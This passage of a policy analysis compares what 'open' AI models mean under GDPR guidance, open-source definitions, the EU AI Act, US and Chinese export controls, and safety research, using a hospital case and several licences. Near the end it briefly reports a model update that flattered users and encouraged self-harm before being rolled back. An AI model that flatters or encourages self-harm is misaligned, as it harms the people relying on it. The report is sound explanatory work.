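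Developers objected that they are only processors, because their customers decide what to use the model for. In *Allocating controllership across the generative AI supply chain*, its response of December 2024, the ICO kept its position and said that a contract cannot override the facts. The objection is reasonable for ordinary prompts, since a customer may well decide alone why it wants a summary of a document, but it is weaker when developers reuse what customers send. Some respondents argued that they should remain processors even when they use that data to improve their own models, because customers benefit too. The ICO rejected this, so a provider that trains on inputs for its own purposes is a controller for that training.

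The ICO also warned that publishing weights cannot be undone. If the weights contain personal data, publishing them discloses that data and must itself be lawful, fair and transparent. The ICO said developers should first erase or anonymise the data, or limit access in a way that suits the type of release. A strict reading would stop developers from publishing most large language models without restrictions, though the ICO did not say so. These are consultation positions. In its *Response to the consultation series on generative AI*, the ICO said it would add them to its existing guidance and that new data legislation might affect them.

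### What the CNIL and the Korean regulator say

The CNIL has kept the term "open source" but uses it loosely. Its analysis *Open source practices in artificial intelligence* (2024) notes that the term has no clear definition and usually refers to publishing the model and its weights. The analysis excludes models available only through an API or a user interface. The CNIL's draft guidance sheet *The legal basis of legitimate interests* (2024) makes published weights the minimum condition for open source and lists other practices separately, including publishing the training data and code and using a permissive licence.

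The CNIL sees both privacy benefits and risks in publishing a model. It notes that outsiders can check whether a published model has memorised personal data and compare it with similar models. With a closed-weight model, they depend much more on what the developer tells them. But the same access helps attackers, and publishing the training data to make audits easier may expose the people whose data it contains.

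French guidance on this point is unfinished. After a public consultation, the CNIL announced in *Synthèse des contributions* (2025) that it would replace its draft sheet with a fuller one on the conditions for lawful open-source release. Its January 2026 sheet on the status of models still leaves the duties of those who supply non-anonymous models to later guidance. Digital Watch's *French data protection authority sets out 2026 GDPR and AI guidance agenda* lists the GDPR's application to such models among the year's planned work. The CNIL's terminology is also unsettled. In August 2026 it updated a tool for tracing models. The English notice, *AI* (2026), says the tool covers "open-weights" models, while the French notice uses "source ouverte" (open source).

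In its August 2025 guidance on generative AI, South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission starts by separating organisations that connect to a hosted service, those that adapt a ready-made model such as Llama, and those that develop their own. The distinction is useful because an organisation that uses a hosted service has to agree with the provider what happens to inputs, whereas one that runs a downloaded model itself has to worry about training data that somebody else chose.

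### A hospital chooses a model

Suppose a French hospital wants a language model to draft discharge letters from doctors' notes. It can buy access to a hosted closed-weight model or download an open-weight model and run it on its own servers.

With the hosted model, the hospital sends a patient's name and diagnosis to the provider for every draft. The hospital is a controller because it decides to use the notes this way. The provider is a processor if it only follows the hospital's instructions, though on the ICO's reasoning it could be a joint controller. The hospital needs a contract that covers retention, subprocessors and training on inputs, and providers' terms on these differ. The GDPR also gives health data extra protection. The EDPB expressly left that protection out of its analysis, so its opinion does not settle whether the hospital may send the notes at all.

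Running the model locally removes that transfer, but the hospital is still the controller of the notes and has to keep them secure. The hospital also now holds a model file that may contain strangers' personal data. According to the CNIL, anyone in the chain who uses a non-anonymous model has obligations under the GDPR.

The hospital should therefore check how the developer trained the model. If it chose R1, it could not check much, because DeepSeek has disclosed so little about the training data. It should also read any regulator's order against DeepSeek to see whether the order concerns how DeepSeek trained the model or only how the app handles data.

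Adapting the model to the hospital's own letters creates a further risk. The CNIL gives a similar example, in which a hospital trains a language model on public text and then on medical reports from which it has removed direct identifiers. Simple questions to the model extract personal data that was in the public text. The hospital can stop testing and assume that the medical data is just as easy to extract, or it can try stronger attacks to find out. Until it knows, it should not share the adapted model with another hospital, because that might disclose its patients' data.

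The local model still seems the better choice for a hospital that can run it securely. Sending notes to a provider exposes identifiable patients every day, while the other people's personal data in the weights is already available to anyone who downloads the model, so one more copy on an internal server adds little risk. But the hospital must be able to explain this reasoning to a regulator, not just say that its model is local.

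### Correction and erasure after the weights are out

People can ask a controller to correct or erase their data, or object to its use, though these rights have limits. If a model is not anonymous, the rights apply to the model as well as to the training data. If a woman finds that a model's output wrongly attributes a criminal conviction to her, she may have to supply the prompts that produce the claim, because the CNIL accepts that developers cannot generally find everything a model has memorised about one person. The claim might also come from a web search connected to the model, or be an error the model generated rather than memorised.

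Retraining the model on corrected data is the most effective remedy, but it is very expensive, so the CNIL weighs the cost against the harm. A developer could in principle refuse a public figure who wants their data removed from a large language model, but should normally find a solution for someone whose insurance settlement appears in an insurance model's answers. If retraining would be disproportionate, the CNIL recommends filtering the system's outputs, provided that nobody can bypass the filters. It prefers general rules against producing personal data to a list of people who have objected, partly because such a list could help an attacker identify the people on it.

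On a hosted service, the provider can add a filter or replace the model for everyone who uses it. If the developer has published the weights, people who run their own copies can remove the filters or may never have had them. The developer can retrain the model and publish a corrected version, but the old copies still work. The GDPR requires a controller to tell recipients about corrections and erasures unless this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. The CNIL suggests contracts that require people to use an updated version. The MIT licence on DeepSeek's R1 does not require this, so DeepSeek could only ask people to update.

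People also train the copies on new data, compress them or merge them with other models, and then publish the results. The CNIL's tracing tool, first released in November 2025, starts from a model that has memorised personal data and finds published descendants that may have kept it. The tool uses public information from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. It can't confirm that a descendant still contains the data, or delete the data from it. If the hospital kept its adapted model private, the tool would not find it, and the woman would have no way of knowing whom to ask.

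## Open-source licences and the EU AI Act: "open" as a set of permissions

Programmers call software "open source" when its licence gives everybody a certain set of permissions. Licences of this kind, such as the MIT licence on DeepSeek's R1, date from long before chatbots. The EU's AI Act uses the same term when it exempts some developers from some of its duties. Neither usage depends on where a user's inputs go. ChatGPT, the Upper Tribunal's example of an "open source" tool, is not open source in either sense, because OpenAI does not license the models behind it to the public.

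### Permissions in software

Programmers write software as source code, text that other programmers can read and change. If a company sells the finished program but keeps the source code to itself, its customers can't see how the program works or repair it. Open-source software comes with its source code and a licence that lets anyone use, study, change and share it. The Open Source Initiative, an American non-profit, maintains the Open Source Definition, the usual test of whether a licence qualifies.

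Being free to download does not make a model open source. In *Meta's LLaMa license is not Open Source*, the Open Source Initiative complained that Meta had confused open source with "resources available to some users under some conditions". Under the organisation's Open Source Definition, a licence may not discriminate against persons, groups or fields of endeavour, so one that excludes weapons makers does not qualify, even if most people would approve of the exclusion. The rule is rigid, but it lets a business reuse code without first studying the moral or commercial views of everyone who wrote it.

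The source code of an AI model is harder to identify. Someone who downloads the weights can run the model and adapt it with further training, much as a programmer adapts source code. But nobody can read weights as a programmer reads code, and the weights don't show how the developer produced them. In that respect, someone with only the weights is more like the customer with only the finished program.

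### The Open Source AI Definition

The Open Source Initiative published version 1.0 of its Open Source AI Definition in October 2024. For a system to qualify, people must be free to use it for any purpose without asking permission, and to study, modify and share it. The developer must also release what people need to modify it: the weights, the complete code for training and running the system, and "data information".

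Data information is a description of the training data and need not include the data itself. It must be detailed enough for a skilled person to build a "substantially equivalent" system. The developer must describe all the data, including any it can't share, and explain how it obtained, selected, labelled and filtered the data. It must also list any data that is public or available from third parties, including for a fee, and say where to get it. Slides from the OSPO Alliance (2025), which promotes open source inside organisations, include the line "We want medical Open Source AI". Hospitals can't put patient records online, so a rule requiring the data itself would exclude most medical models.

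Few well-known models meet the definition. The slides list OLMo and Pythia, both from non-profit research groups, as examples of open-source AI, and list Llama, Mixtral and Granite as non-compliant. DeepSeek's R1 also fails, because the company has disclosed too little about its training data. Its MIT licence is not enough, since the definition reserves the term "Open Source weights" for weights released with the data information and the training code.

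Some critics think the definition asks too little. *Open Source AI Definition Erodes the Meaning of "Open Source"* (Kühn, 2024) objected that the public cannot reproduce a system without stronger rules on disclosing and licensing the training data. Kühn wrote that the Initiative had refused such rules because no existing system could have met them, and that this benefited companies that wanted the label for their existing products. He expected a good definition to take at least a decade and wanted the Initiative to reissue its text as recommendations. He did not claim to know what the right definition was, and was unsure whether it would have to require freely licensed training data.

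In *Training data access*, a discussion on the Initiative's forum, one contributor defended the weaker rule by arguing that nobody can train a competitive language model entirely on freely licensed data, so a strict definition would cover little beyond toys and research models. This is a good argument against requiring freely licensed data, but a weaker one against requiring developers to publish whatever data they used. OLMo's developer, the Allen Institute for AI, publishes its training data, although other people own the copyright in much of it. A definition that required publication would have covered at least one serious model but excluded the medical models.

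Other critics thought the definition too demanding or too blunt. A Meta spokesperson said that there was "no single open source AI definition" and that older definitions could not capture the complexity of current models (Axios, *Meta, OSI tussle over definition of open source AI*, 2024). Peter Zaitsev, the founder of the database company Percona, told ITPro that he would have preferred a spectrum to a "one size fits all" test (*New definition of open source AI is "flawed", experts say*). Open Future's *The Open Source AI Definition is a step forward* argues that the open-source perspective is a good starting point for the issue of training data but can't settle it entirely, because the issue also matters in fields such as open education and open culture.

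Meta is right that the older software definition did not anticipate training data, but the Llama 3 licences fail even that definition because they restrict what people may use the models for and exclude some users altogether. The Open Source Initiative said in *Meta's LLaMa license is still not Open Source* that it did not need the new definition to reject them.

### What the AI Act excuses

The AI Act has separate rules for AI systems, such as a finished chatbot or a program that sorts job applications, and for the general-purpose AI models underneath many of them. Article 2(12), which appears in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), exempts systems released under free and open-source licences. The Act still applies to high-risk systems, practices that Article 5 bans, and systems under Article 50, which among other things requires chatbot providers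 to tell people that they are talking to a machine.

Article 2(12) exempts much less than it appears to, because its exceptions cover nearly everything that the Act regulates in AI systems. An open-source spam filter is exempt, for example, but its developer would have had few duties under the Act anyway, apart from supporting its staff's understanding of AI.

The exemption for models matters more. In the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the EU's executive normally counts a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ floating-point operations, meaning individual calculations, and it can generate language, or images or video from text. The European Commission's *General FAQ* lists what the provider must then do:

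- keep technical documentation for the authorities
- give documentation to companies that build products on the model
- adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law
- publish a summary of the training content
- appoint a representative in the EU, if the provider is based elsewhere.

Articles 53(2) and 54(6) remove the two documentation duties and the duty to appoint a representative if the provider releases the model under a free and open-source licence and publishes certain information. The copyright policy and the training summary remain compulsory.

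The reasons for the exemption are in the Act's recitals, the introductory paragraphs that courts use to interpret it. According to recital 102, models under open-source licences help research and economic growth, and a developer that publishes the weights, the architecture and information on usage is already highly transparent. Under recital 103, anyone who charges for the model does not qualify for the exemption. According to recital 104, a release under an open-source licence may reveal little about the training data or about compliance with copyright, so the duties on those two subjects still apply.

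The argument from transparency is only partly convincing. The authorities' file would cover the training process, computing resources and energy consumption, and nobody can reliably work these out from the weights. The file for companies that build on the model would cover where the training data came from and how the developer curated it. The EDPB expects an organisation that deploys a model to check whether the developer trained it lawfully, so the AI Act removes a document that would help with that GDPR check. The French hospital might get better documentation with a hosted closed-weight model than with an open-weight one. The public training summary provides some of the missing information.

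### Why the most powerful models lose the exemption

A provider can't use the exemption if its model has "systemic risk", the Act's term for risks specific to the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a hundred times the threshold for a general-purpose model, and the Commission can also designate models below that level. The provider of such a model has all the ordinary duties and must also notify the Commission, test the model against deliberate attacks, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

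Since the exemption rests on transparency, extending it to these extra duties would make little sense. Publishing a model's weights gives outsiders some information about it but does not test it or make it safer. Whether an open-weight model is more dangerous than a closed-weight one is a separate question from what its licence permits. But the Act goes further than this argument requires, because providers of models with systemic risk must also produce the ordinary documentation.

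A rough calculation indicates where the line falls. Training takes about six operations for each weight that the model uses, multiplied by the number of tokens in the training data. The base of DeepSeek's R1 uses about 37 billion of its 671 billion weights for any one token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens:

6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴

That is about a third of the threshold, so the presumption may well not apply to R1, even counting the further training that turned the base into R1. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) describes a model with 816 billion weights that uses 42 billion at a time. By the same arithmetic, it would cross the threshold at about 40 trillion tokens. If Meta used more than that, the model would not normally qualify for the exemption under any licence. Constantin (2026), in *Meta's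 new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*, observed that the exemption's upper limit is exactly where frontier models start.

### The Commission's three conditions

In July 2025, the European Commission published guidelines on how it would decide whether a model qualifies. They do not bind providers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission will base its enforcement on the guidelines.

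The licence must let people access, use, modify and distribute the model. Anyone must be able to get the model without paying. The provider may verify users for safety reasons but may not discriminate unfairly, for example by country of origin. It can require people to credit it, or to distribute any modified versions under the same terms. It can't limit the model to research or non-commercial use, forbid redistribution, or require a separate licence for certain commercial uses or for companies with more than a certain number of users.

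The guidelines are less clear on safety restrictions. In one paragraph, the Commission says that the licence should allow use without any restrictions except requirements to give attribution and to pass the model on under the same terms. Four paragraphs later, it allows terms that reasonably restrict uses posing a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights, if they are proportionate and non-discriminatory. This would probably permit a ban on using a model to design weapons, but not a long list of bans on uses that the developer would rather not be associated with.

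The provider must also not make money from access to the model. This rules out charging for access, allowing free academic use but charging for commercial use, requiring users to buy support before they can use it, and hosting the model only on the provider's own website with paid access or advertisements. The Commission treats collecting personal data the same way unless the provider needs it strictly for security. A developer could therefore lose the exemption by using a download form that gathers email addresses for marketing. Optional paid services, including premium versions, are acceptable as long as the model itself stays free.

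Finally, the provider must publish the weights, the architecture and information on how to use the model. The usage information must cover at least what kinds of input and output the model handles, what it can and can't do, and what a company needs to build it into a product. The provider does not have to publish the training data or the training code.

The Act's definition of "free and open-source" thus has looser requirements for training data than the Open Source Initiative's definition of "open source", and it allows some restrictions on use that the Initiative rejects. But it is stricter about money, because a developer that charged for a model would lose the Act's exemption even if the model had an MIT licence. The Initiative's software definition has always allowed people to sell open-source software.

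### Three licences

In August 2026 Meta released Muse Glimmer, a model with 30 billion weights that can run on a personal computer. Meta chose Apache 2.0, a widely used permissive licence (Davison, 2026, *Meta launches open AI model*). The licence lets anyone use, change, sell and share the work, on conditions such as keeping copyright notices and marking changed files. It doesn't restrict who can use the work or for what purpose, so it clearly meets the licence condition. Muse Glimmer should be exempt if Meta also publishes the required usage information and the model stays below the systemic-risk level.

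Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025 under its own licence, the *Llama 4 Community License Agreement*. A company whose products had more than 700 million monthly users at that time must ask Meta for a separate licence. This affects only a handful of Meta's largest rivals, and a company that grew past the limit later would not need one. But the Commission's list of disqualifying terms includes user thresholds, with no exception for high ones.

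A more serious problem is that the licence incorporates Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy*, which denies individuals living in the EU and companies based there the rights to Llama 4's multimodal models, those that handle images as well as text. With this exclusion, the licence can hardly meet the EU's test of access for anyone interested. The policy also forbids spam and fake reviews, among other things. Whether or not those bans count as proportionate safety terms, the licence fails on other grounds.

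The Canadian company Cohere released the weights of Command A in March 2025 under CC BY-NC, a Creative Commons licence that permits copying and adaptation only for non-commercial purposes. A university can study the model freely, but a shop needs a separate agreement to use it to answer customers. This restriction fails the licence condition. Cohere also sells commercial rights, and the Commission's first example of monetisation is free academic use combined with paid commercial use. Cohere therefore has to meet the documentation duties and appoint a representative in the EU, even though anyone can download the weights.

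| Model | Licence | Meets the AI Act's licence condition | Open source under the Open Source Initiative's AI definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo | Apache 2.0 | Yes | Yes |
| DeepSeek R1 | MIT | Yes | No, too little about the training data |
| Muse Glimmer | Apache 2.0 | Yes | Only if Meta provides the data information and training code |
| Llama 4 | Meta's own | No, user threshold and exclusion of Europeans | No |
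| Command A | CC BY-NC | No, non-commercial use only | No |

All five are open-weight models.

### Openwashing

Critics use "openwashing", modelled on "greenwashing", to describe companies claiming the reputation of open source without providing what the term promises. *Rethinking open source generative AI* (2024), by Andreas Liesenfeld and Mark Dingemanse, compares more than 45 generative AI systems on 14 features, including training data, documentation and licence. It finds that many of the supposedly open-source systems were "open weight" at best and that developers often withheld information about their training data. It warns that if the AI Act relied on the licence alone, companies would have a reason to choose a suitable licence and disclose little else. The Decoder's *Meta accused of "open washing" AI models, clashing with open-source purists* reports criticism that Meta could exploit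 regulatory loopholes by defining "open source" for itself.

The Commission's guidelines only partly address this problem. A company can't claim the exemption by calling a licence like Llama's open source, but it can still qualify with an Apache licence and a thin account of its training data. The financial incentive to claim the exemption seems modest, though, and reputation is probably a stronger motive for calling a model open. The exemption only spares a large company from preparing two sets of documents and appointing a representative, and the company loses it once its model reaches the systemic-risk level.

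David Widder, Meredith Whittaker and Sarah Myers West argue in *Why 'open' AI systems are actually closed, and why this matters* (2024) that even a generous release does little to spread power, because a few companies control the computers, data and development tools needed to build a large model. Their argument is persuasive about training new models from scratch but less so about using existing ones, since a hospital with a good server can run and adapt an open-weight model without depending on its developer.

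Defenders of partial release argue that even when weights come under a restrictive licence, people can keep their inputs on their own machines and researchers can test what a model has memorised. Even the Open Source Initiative said it was pleased to see Meta lowering barriers to powerful AI. Liesenfeld and Dingemanse also think that openness comes in degrees, but they object to developers calling a partial release "open" without qualification. Grading systems such as the Model Openness Framework can record those degrees, but an official who must decide whether to demand documents from a developer still needs a threshold.

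The criticism may have changed how companies describe their models. According to Euronews coverage excerpted in the Open Source Initiative's *Euro News*, Meta called Llama 4 "open weight" instead of open source after criticism that Llama did not meet the Initiative's definition. Meta also describes Muse Spark Open as "open-weight", although it kept "Open" in the product's name.

### The position in December 2026

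The Commission gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. It can now evaluate models, restrict their access to the EU market, and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). A developer that wrongly assumes it is exempt, and so has no documentation to show, could be fined.

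The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026 but left the open-source provisions unchanged. Osborne Clarke's marked-up text shows no change to Articles 2(12), 53(2) or 54(6), and White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* lists no changes to them among the main amendments. The reform does affect some open-source systems indirectly, by adding a ban on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. The ban takes effect in December 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act*. Because it is part of Article 5, it also applies to systems released under open-source licences.

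Providers of such systems must build in reasonable safeguards and correct misuse that is discovered. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) says that what counts as a reasonable correction depends partly on how the provider distributed the system, and gives open-source release as an example. A developer that publishes the weights of an image generator can train it to refuse such requests before release, but later corrections raise the same difficulty as erasure under the GDPR. The regulation does not say how much correction would be enough in that case.

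The Commission does not appear to have decided publicly whether any particular model qualifies for the exemption. Providers make the first assessment themselves. Gao (2026) reports in the Chinese outlet Yicai that a company building on a model can complain to the Commission's AI Office if it thinks the provider's documentation falls short. A case could therefore start when a provider refuses to supply documents because it considers itself exempt. Llama 4, Command A and the original R1 came out before 2 August 2025, so their providers have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The first dispute is more likely to concern a newer release, such as Muse Glimmer or Muse Spark Open, because newer releases have no grace period.

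## Export controls: "open" means already published

Cohere's Command A fails the AI Act's licence condition because its licence forbids commercial use. That restriction would matter little for export controls, because anyone can already download the weights, and a rule against sending them abroad would not stop anyone from getting them.

Export law lets a government decide who abroad may receive goods and knowledge that could strengthen a rival's army or help somebody build a weapon. An exporter applies for a licence (a government permit, not a copyright licence), and officials consider the item, the buyer and the likely use. Refusing a licence works only if the buyer can't get the item elsewhere. It can keep a company's secret design for a jet-engine blade from a foreign buyer, but if the design is already in engineering libraries, the company loses a sale and the buyer can still read the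 design.

### The American test

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover American goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses. Under section 734.7, unclassified (not officially secret) technology or software is "published" once it is available to the public "without restrictions upon its further dissemination". Published material falls outside the regulations, so nobody needs a licence to send it abroad.

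*§ 734.7 Published*, in the government's online code (eCFR), counts information as published when it is available through, for example, a subscription that anyone can buy, a public library, a conference open to the interested public, or a public website. It also counts a manuscript, dataset or algorithm as published when its author sends it to co-authors, journal reviewers or conference organisers, intending to make it public if they accept it. A scientist can therefore send a draft to a foreign reviewer before it appears.

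An open-source licence is neither necessary nor sufficient for something to count as published. If a programmer writes a tool for one client under the MIT licence, the client may share it with anyone, but the tool isn't published until somebody makes it public. A journal article is published even though copyright law stops readers from reprinting it. Material sold by subscription also counts as published, whereas a developer that charges for a model loses the AI Act's exemption.

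The phrase about further dissemination is ambiguous, but it more likely refers to confidentiality agreements and releases to selected recipients than to licences that forbid people to pass the weights on. Such a licence does restrict dissemination in the ordinary sense. But if copyright limits alone disqualified a work, most library books would not count as published, and libraries are on the list. On the more likely reading, Command A's weights are published. It is less clear whether weights would count as published if the developer approved each download applicant individually.

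Officials also have to apply the test to each part of a system separately. Anyone may use ChatGPT, but its weights are unpublished because users receive only its answers. A developer that posts its weights may still keep its training methods secret, as most do at least in part. If an American developer taught those methods to a foreign firm, having published the weights would not be a defense.

The regulations make two exceptions. Published encryption software stays under control unless its source code meets further criteria. Files posted online also stay under control if they are ready to load into a 3D printer or computer-controlled machine tool to make a gun or its frame. The government decided that files this close to a working weapon were worth controlling, even though the usual reasoning is that a control achieves little when anyone can copy the file. The text in force in August 2026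 had no similar exception for model weights.

### The AI Diffusion rule

BIS applied this logic to AI most fully in its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, a January 2025 rule usually called the AI Diffusion rule. The rule aimed to control the spread of advanced AI while promoting its economic and social benefits, according to Akin Gump's *BIS Issues New Framework for AI Diffusion* (2025). Much of the rule concerned chips, but it also created classification 4E091 (4 for computers, E for technology) for model weights.

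BIS's press release, *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025), announced controls on "certain closed" model weights. The rule's official summary uses a clearer phrase, "certain advanced closed-weight dual-use AI models". Both phrases refer to model weights, whereas "closed AI Tools" in the Kansas order reflected a concern with keeping inputs confidential.

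4E091 did not cover published weights, however powerful the model. For unpublished weights, the control began at 10²⁶ training operations. That threshold is ten times the level at which the AI Act presumes systemic risk and roughly thirty times the estimated training compute of the base model for DeepSeek's R1.

The rule also left out closed-weight models that were less powerful than the strongest open-weight model, so the threshold for control could rise as stronger open-weight models were released. Suppose a company trains a closed-weight model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations at a time when no open-weight model has used more than 5 × 10²⁵. The company needs a licence to send its weights abroad. A competitor then publishes the weights of a model that used 3 × 10²⁶. If officials compare models by training compute, the first company no longer needs a licence, although its weights are still secret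 and unchanged. This applies wherever the competitor is based, so a Chinese release could have removed the licence requirement for an American model.

This follows from the general logic, since a foreign buyer who can download the stronger model gains little from the weaker one. But compute is a crude measure of what a model can do. Developers keep finding ways to get more capability from the same amount of compute, and a smaller model trained on specialised biological data might be better at one dangerous task than a larger general model. An unpublished model could therefore fall below the compute threshold and still give a buyer a capability that no published model has.

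4E091 applied to transfers of model weights, so it did not cover foreign customers who only typed questions into a hosted service. The rule also let companies from the United States and a group of close allies receive controlled weights without individual licences.

The rule took effect on 13 January 2025, but exporters did not have to comply until 15 May, according to Faegre Drinker's *U.S. Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule Implementing Its Framework* (2025). On 13 May, BIS announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it. 4E091 therefore shows how American officials thought the line between open and closed should work, but not how developers would have responded to it.

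### American law in December 2026

BIS said in May 2025 that it would formally rescind the rule and publish a replacement. No replacement control on weights appears to be in force. A rule's text stays in place even if the agency promises not to enforce it, so a careful exporter would still check the current control list.

Section 734.7 keeps published weights outside the regulations. For unpublished weights, the general rules still require a licence to export them to embargoed countries, to organisations on the government's restricted lists, or for certain military and weapons uses. An American developer usually does not need a licence to put its unpublished weights in an ordinary commercial data centre in an allied country.

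The main American controls on AI now apply to chips, and a company can't exempt a chip by posting it online. These controls have helped keep OpenAI and Anthropic ahead, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), though Chinese developers are finding ways around them.

### China's draft of October 2026

China proposed its own controls on 16 October 2026. The commerce ministry, 商务部 (2026), and the science ministry want to add 40 technologies to the catalogue of those that are banned from export or need an export licence. Of these, 23 concern AI: large models, agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks), computing clusters and information processing. The public could comment until 15 November, and the ministries do not appear to have issued a final list since.

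The draft would ban exports of AI technology for generating and mutating malicious code, and would restrict exports of technology for finding software vulnerabilities. It would also restrict a large model's core technology if the model took at least 10²⁶ operations to train, has at least two trillion weights, or is among the world's ten most capable models, according to 荣智慧 (2026), in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, an article from the Chinese magazine 南风窗. BIS chose the same compute figure for 4E091. Exporters could not send abroad a model trained on what China classes as "core data", and would need a licence for a model of any size trained on "important data", according to ChinaTechNews.com's *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (2026).

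The ministry would exempt AI technology from the controls if it is already in the "public domain" through open-source release, academic papers or similar means. "Public domain" here evidently means that the public can get the technology, because DeepSeek still holds the copyright in models that it licenses under MIT terms. In copyright law, the term means that nobody owns the work. The announcement does not define open source. An official who took that term strictly might refuse to count weights under a non-commercial licence, but the words "or similar means" suggest that public availability is enough.

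A company releasing restricted technology for the first time would need a licence, because the release would count as an export, but the ministry would grant it automatically. *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (谢 and 黄, Xinhua, 2026) quotes a spokesperson describing the process as, in effect, file and export at once. Chinese companies that build and run their own computing centres abroad would get the same treatment. Technology on the banned list presumably could not get such a licence, so publishing it after the rules take effect would be an offence and would not exempt it from them.

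The spokesperson said the central question is whether restricted technology moves from China to another country. Installing a restricted model on a customer's computers abroad would therefore need a licence. Letting foreigners use the same model through an app, a website or an API would not, nor would putting a lightweight version on a device. AsiaOne cites a Reuters report from July that Chinese officials had talked to Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI about going further and limiting overseas access to the country's most advanced models.

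The draft and privacy law favour different arrangements for the French hospital that wants help with discharge letters, because the ministry is protecting model weights and the hospital's regulator is protecting patients' notes. If the hospital chose an unpublished Chinese model above the thresholds, the developer would need a licence to install it on the hospital's own servers, where the notes would stay. The developer would need no licence to serve the hospital from China, but each letter would then require sending a patient's details abroad.

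| What the developer does | AI Diffusion rule, never enforced | US law, December 2026 | China's draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sends abroad weights that anyone can already download | Not controlled | Not controlled | Not controlled |
| Publishes powerful weights for the first time | No licence | No licence | Automatic licence if the technology is restricted |
| Sends powerful unpublished weights to a foreign customer | Licence, with exceptions for allies | Licence only for certain countries, customers and uses | Licence if restricted, ban if prohibited |
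| Lets foreign customers use the model through an API | Outside the weights control | Outside any weights control | Not controlled |

### Registration in the meantime

Part of the Chinese scheme already applies. Until the final catalogue takes effect, companies must register with the commerce ministry before they transfer ownership of a listed technology abroad, license it for use abroad or come under foreign control. They must also register exports that had begun but not finished by 16 October. Companies must judge for themselves whether they are covered, according to the ministry's answers in 金融界's *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026).

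Manus, which developed an AI agent in China, moved its headquarters to Singapore in 2025 and agreed to sell itself to Meta for more than $2 billion. Chinese authorities prohibited the purchase in April 2026, and Manus said in August that it was independent again. 荣智慧 describes the case as an important influence on the new controls. A sale like this transfers unpublished code and know-how, which a published model doesn't include.

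Within a week of the announcement, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV wrote that DeepSeek and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, had registered and "obtained open-source and overseas licensing rights". Neither company had confirmed this when the news reports appeared. If the post is right, registration works more like permission than notification, since a company would not obtain rights just by telling the ministry its plans, and developers known for publishing their weights are asking the ministry before they do so.

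### The incentive to publish

Under both countries' approaches, a developer can take its weights out of export control by publishing them. Moonshot's Kimi K3, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max and Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 each have more than two trillion weights, which exceeds the draft's size limit. 荣智慧 concludes that the published versions of Kimi and Qwen would fall outside the controls, while ERNIE, whose weights Baidu has not published, would be covered. DeepSeek's V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion weights, below the size limit, but ranks among the top ten. It would also fall outside the controls, because DeepSeek has posted the full weights under the MIT licence.

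The argument against requiring an export licence for open weights is strongest once they are online. A licence requirement would then burden law-abiding companies at home, such as a cloud provider installing the model for a customer in Brazil, even though the customer could download the same file directly. It would also hamper scientists who work with foreign colleagues. In the United States, requiring official approval before publication would also face a constitutional challenge, because courts are very reluctant to let officials license speech in advance, though they have not settled how far weights count as speech. The Chinese government has a commercial motive for not requiring a licence. Chinese models have gained users abroad through low prices and improving quality, and the ministry says it wants to support open-source development.

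The argument is weak because it assumes publication has already happened. Before release, a government can still prevent the transfer. Under 4E091, a developer could have needed a licence to send its weights to one company in India, but not to post them online, where that company and any army or criminal group could download them. If requiring a licence for the single transfer had any security purpose, exempting the public release is hard to defend on security grounds. The exception for gun files also shows that American law can keep a published item under control when officials think the danger justifies it. A similar exception for weights would be much harder to write, because people can use the same weights for attacks and for legitimate work such as drafting discharge letters.

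It is uncertain how much the incentive would change behaviour, and no developer is known to have published a model to escape export rules. A company that releases its weights can no longer sell exclusive access to them, which is a large loss compared with the effort of filling in an application form. The exemption covers only what the company has released, so a later unpublished version and the training methods remain controlled. The incentive would matter most to developers that were already inclined to publish because they want users, reputation or influence more than licence fees. DeepSeek was publishing its models long before the draft existed, so its releases are not evidence that export rules encourage publication.

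China's draft deals with the weakness better than American law does, at least on paper. It exempts what is already public but treats a first release as an export, so officials would know about the release beforehand and would have a procedure they could tighten later. The procedure would be little more than a record of releases if officials always approved, but if they started refusing, it would become a licensing system for publishing models, and developers could no longer remove their weights from export control simply by posting them.

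## Safety researchers: "open" means that the weights cannot be recalled

Many safety researchers call a model "open" once the public can download its weights, because nobody can recall the copies after that. The licence matters little here, since neither Cohere nor DeepSeek can retrieve the downloaded copies of Command A and R1. For the same reason, Chinese officials who wanted to keep a model's weights in the country would have to refuse the developer before the first release, but the researchers worry less about borders than about what people anywhere might do with a powerful model.

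### What the developer gives up

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model it offered in ChatGPT, and outsiders found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to an earlier version. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which had more than three million downloads a month from Hugging Face. If somebody found a similar fault in that model, OpenAI couldn't repair the copies already downloaded.

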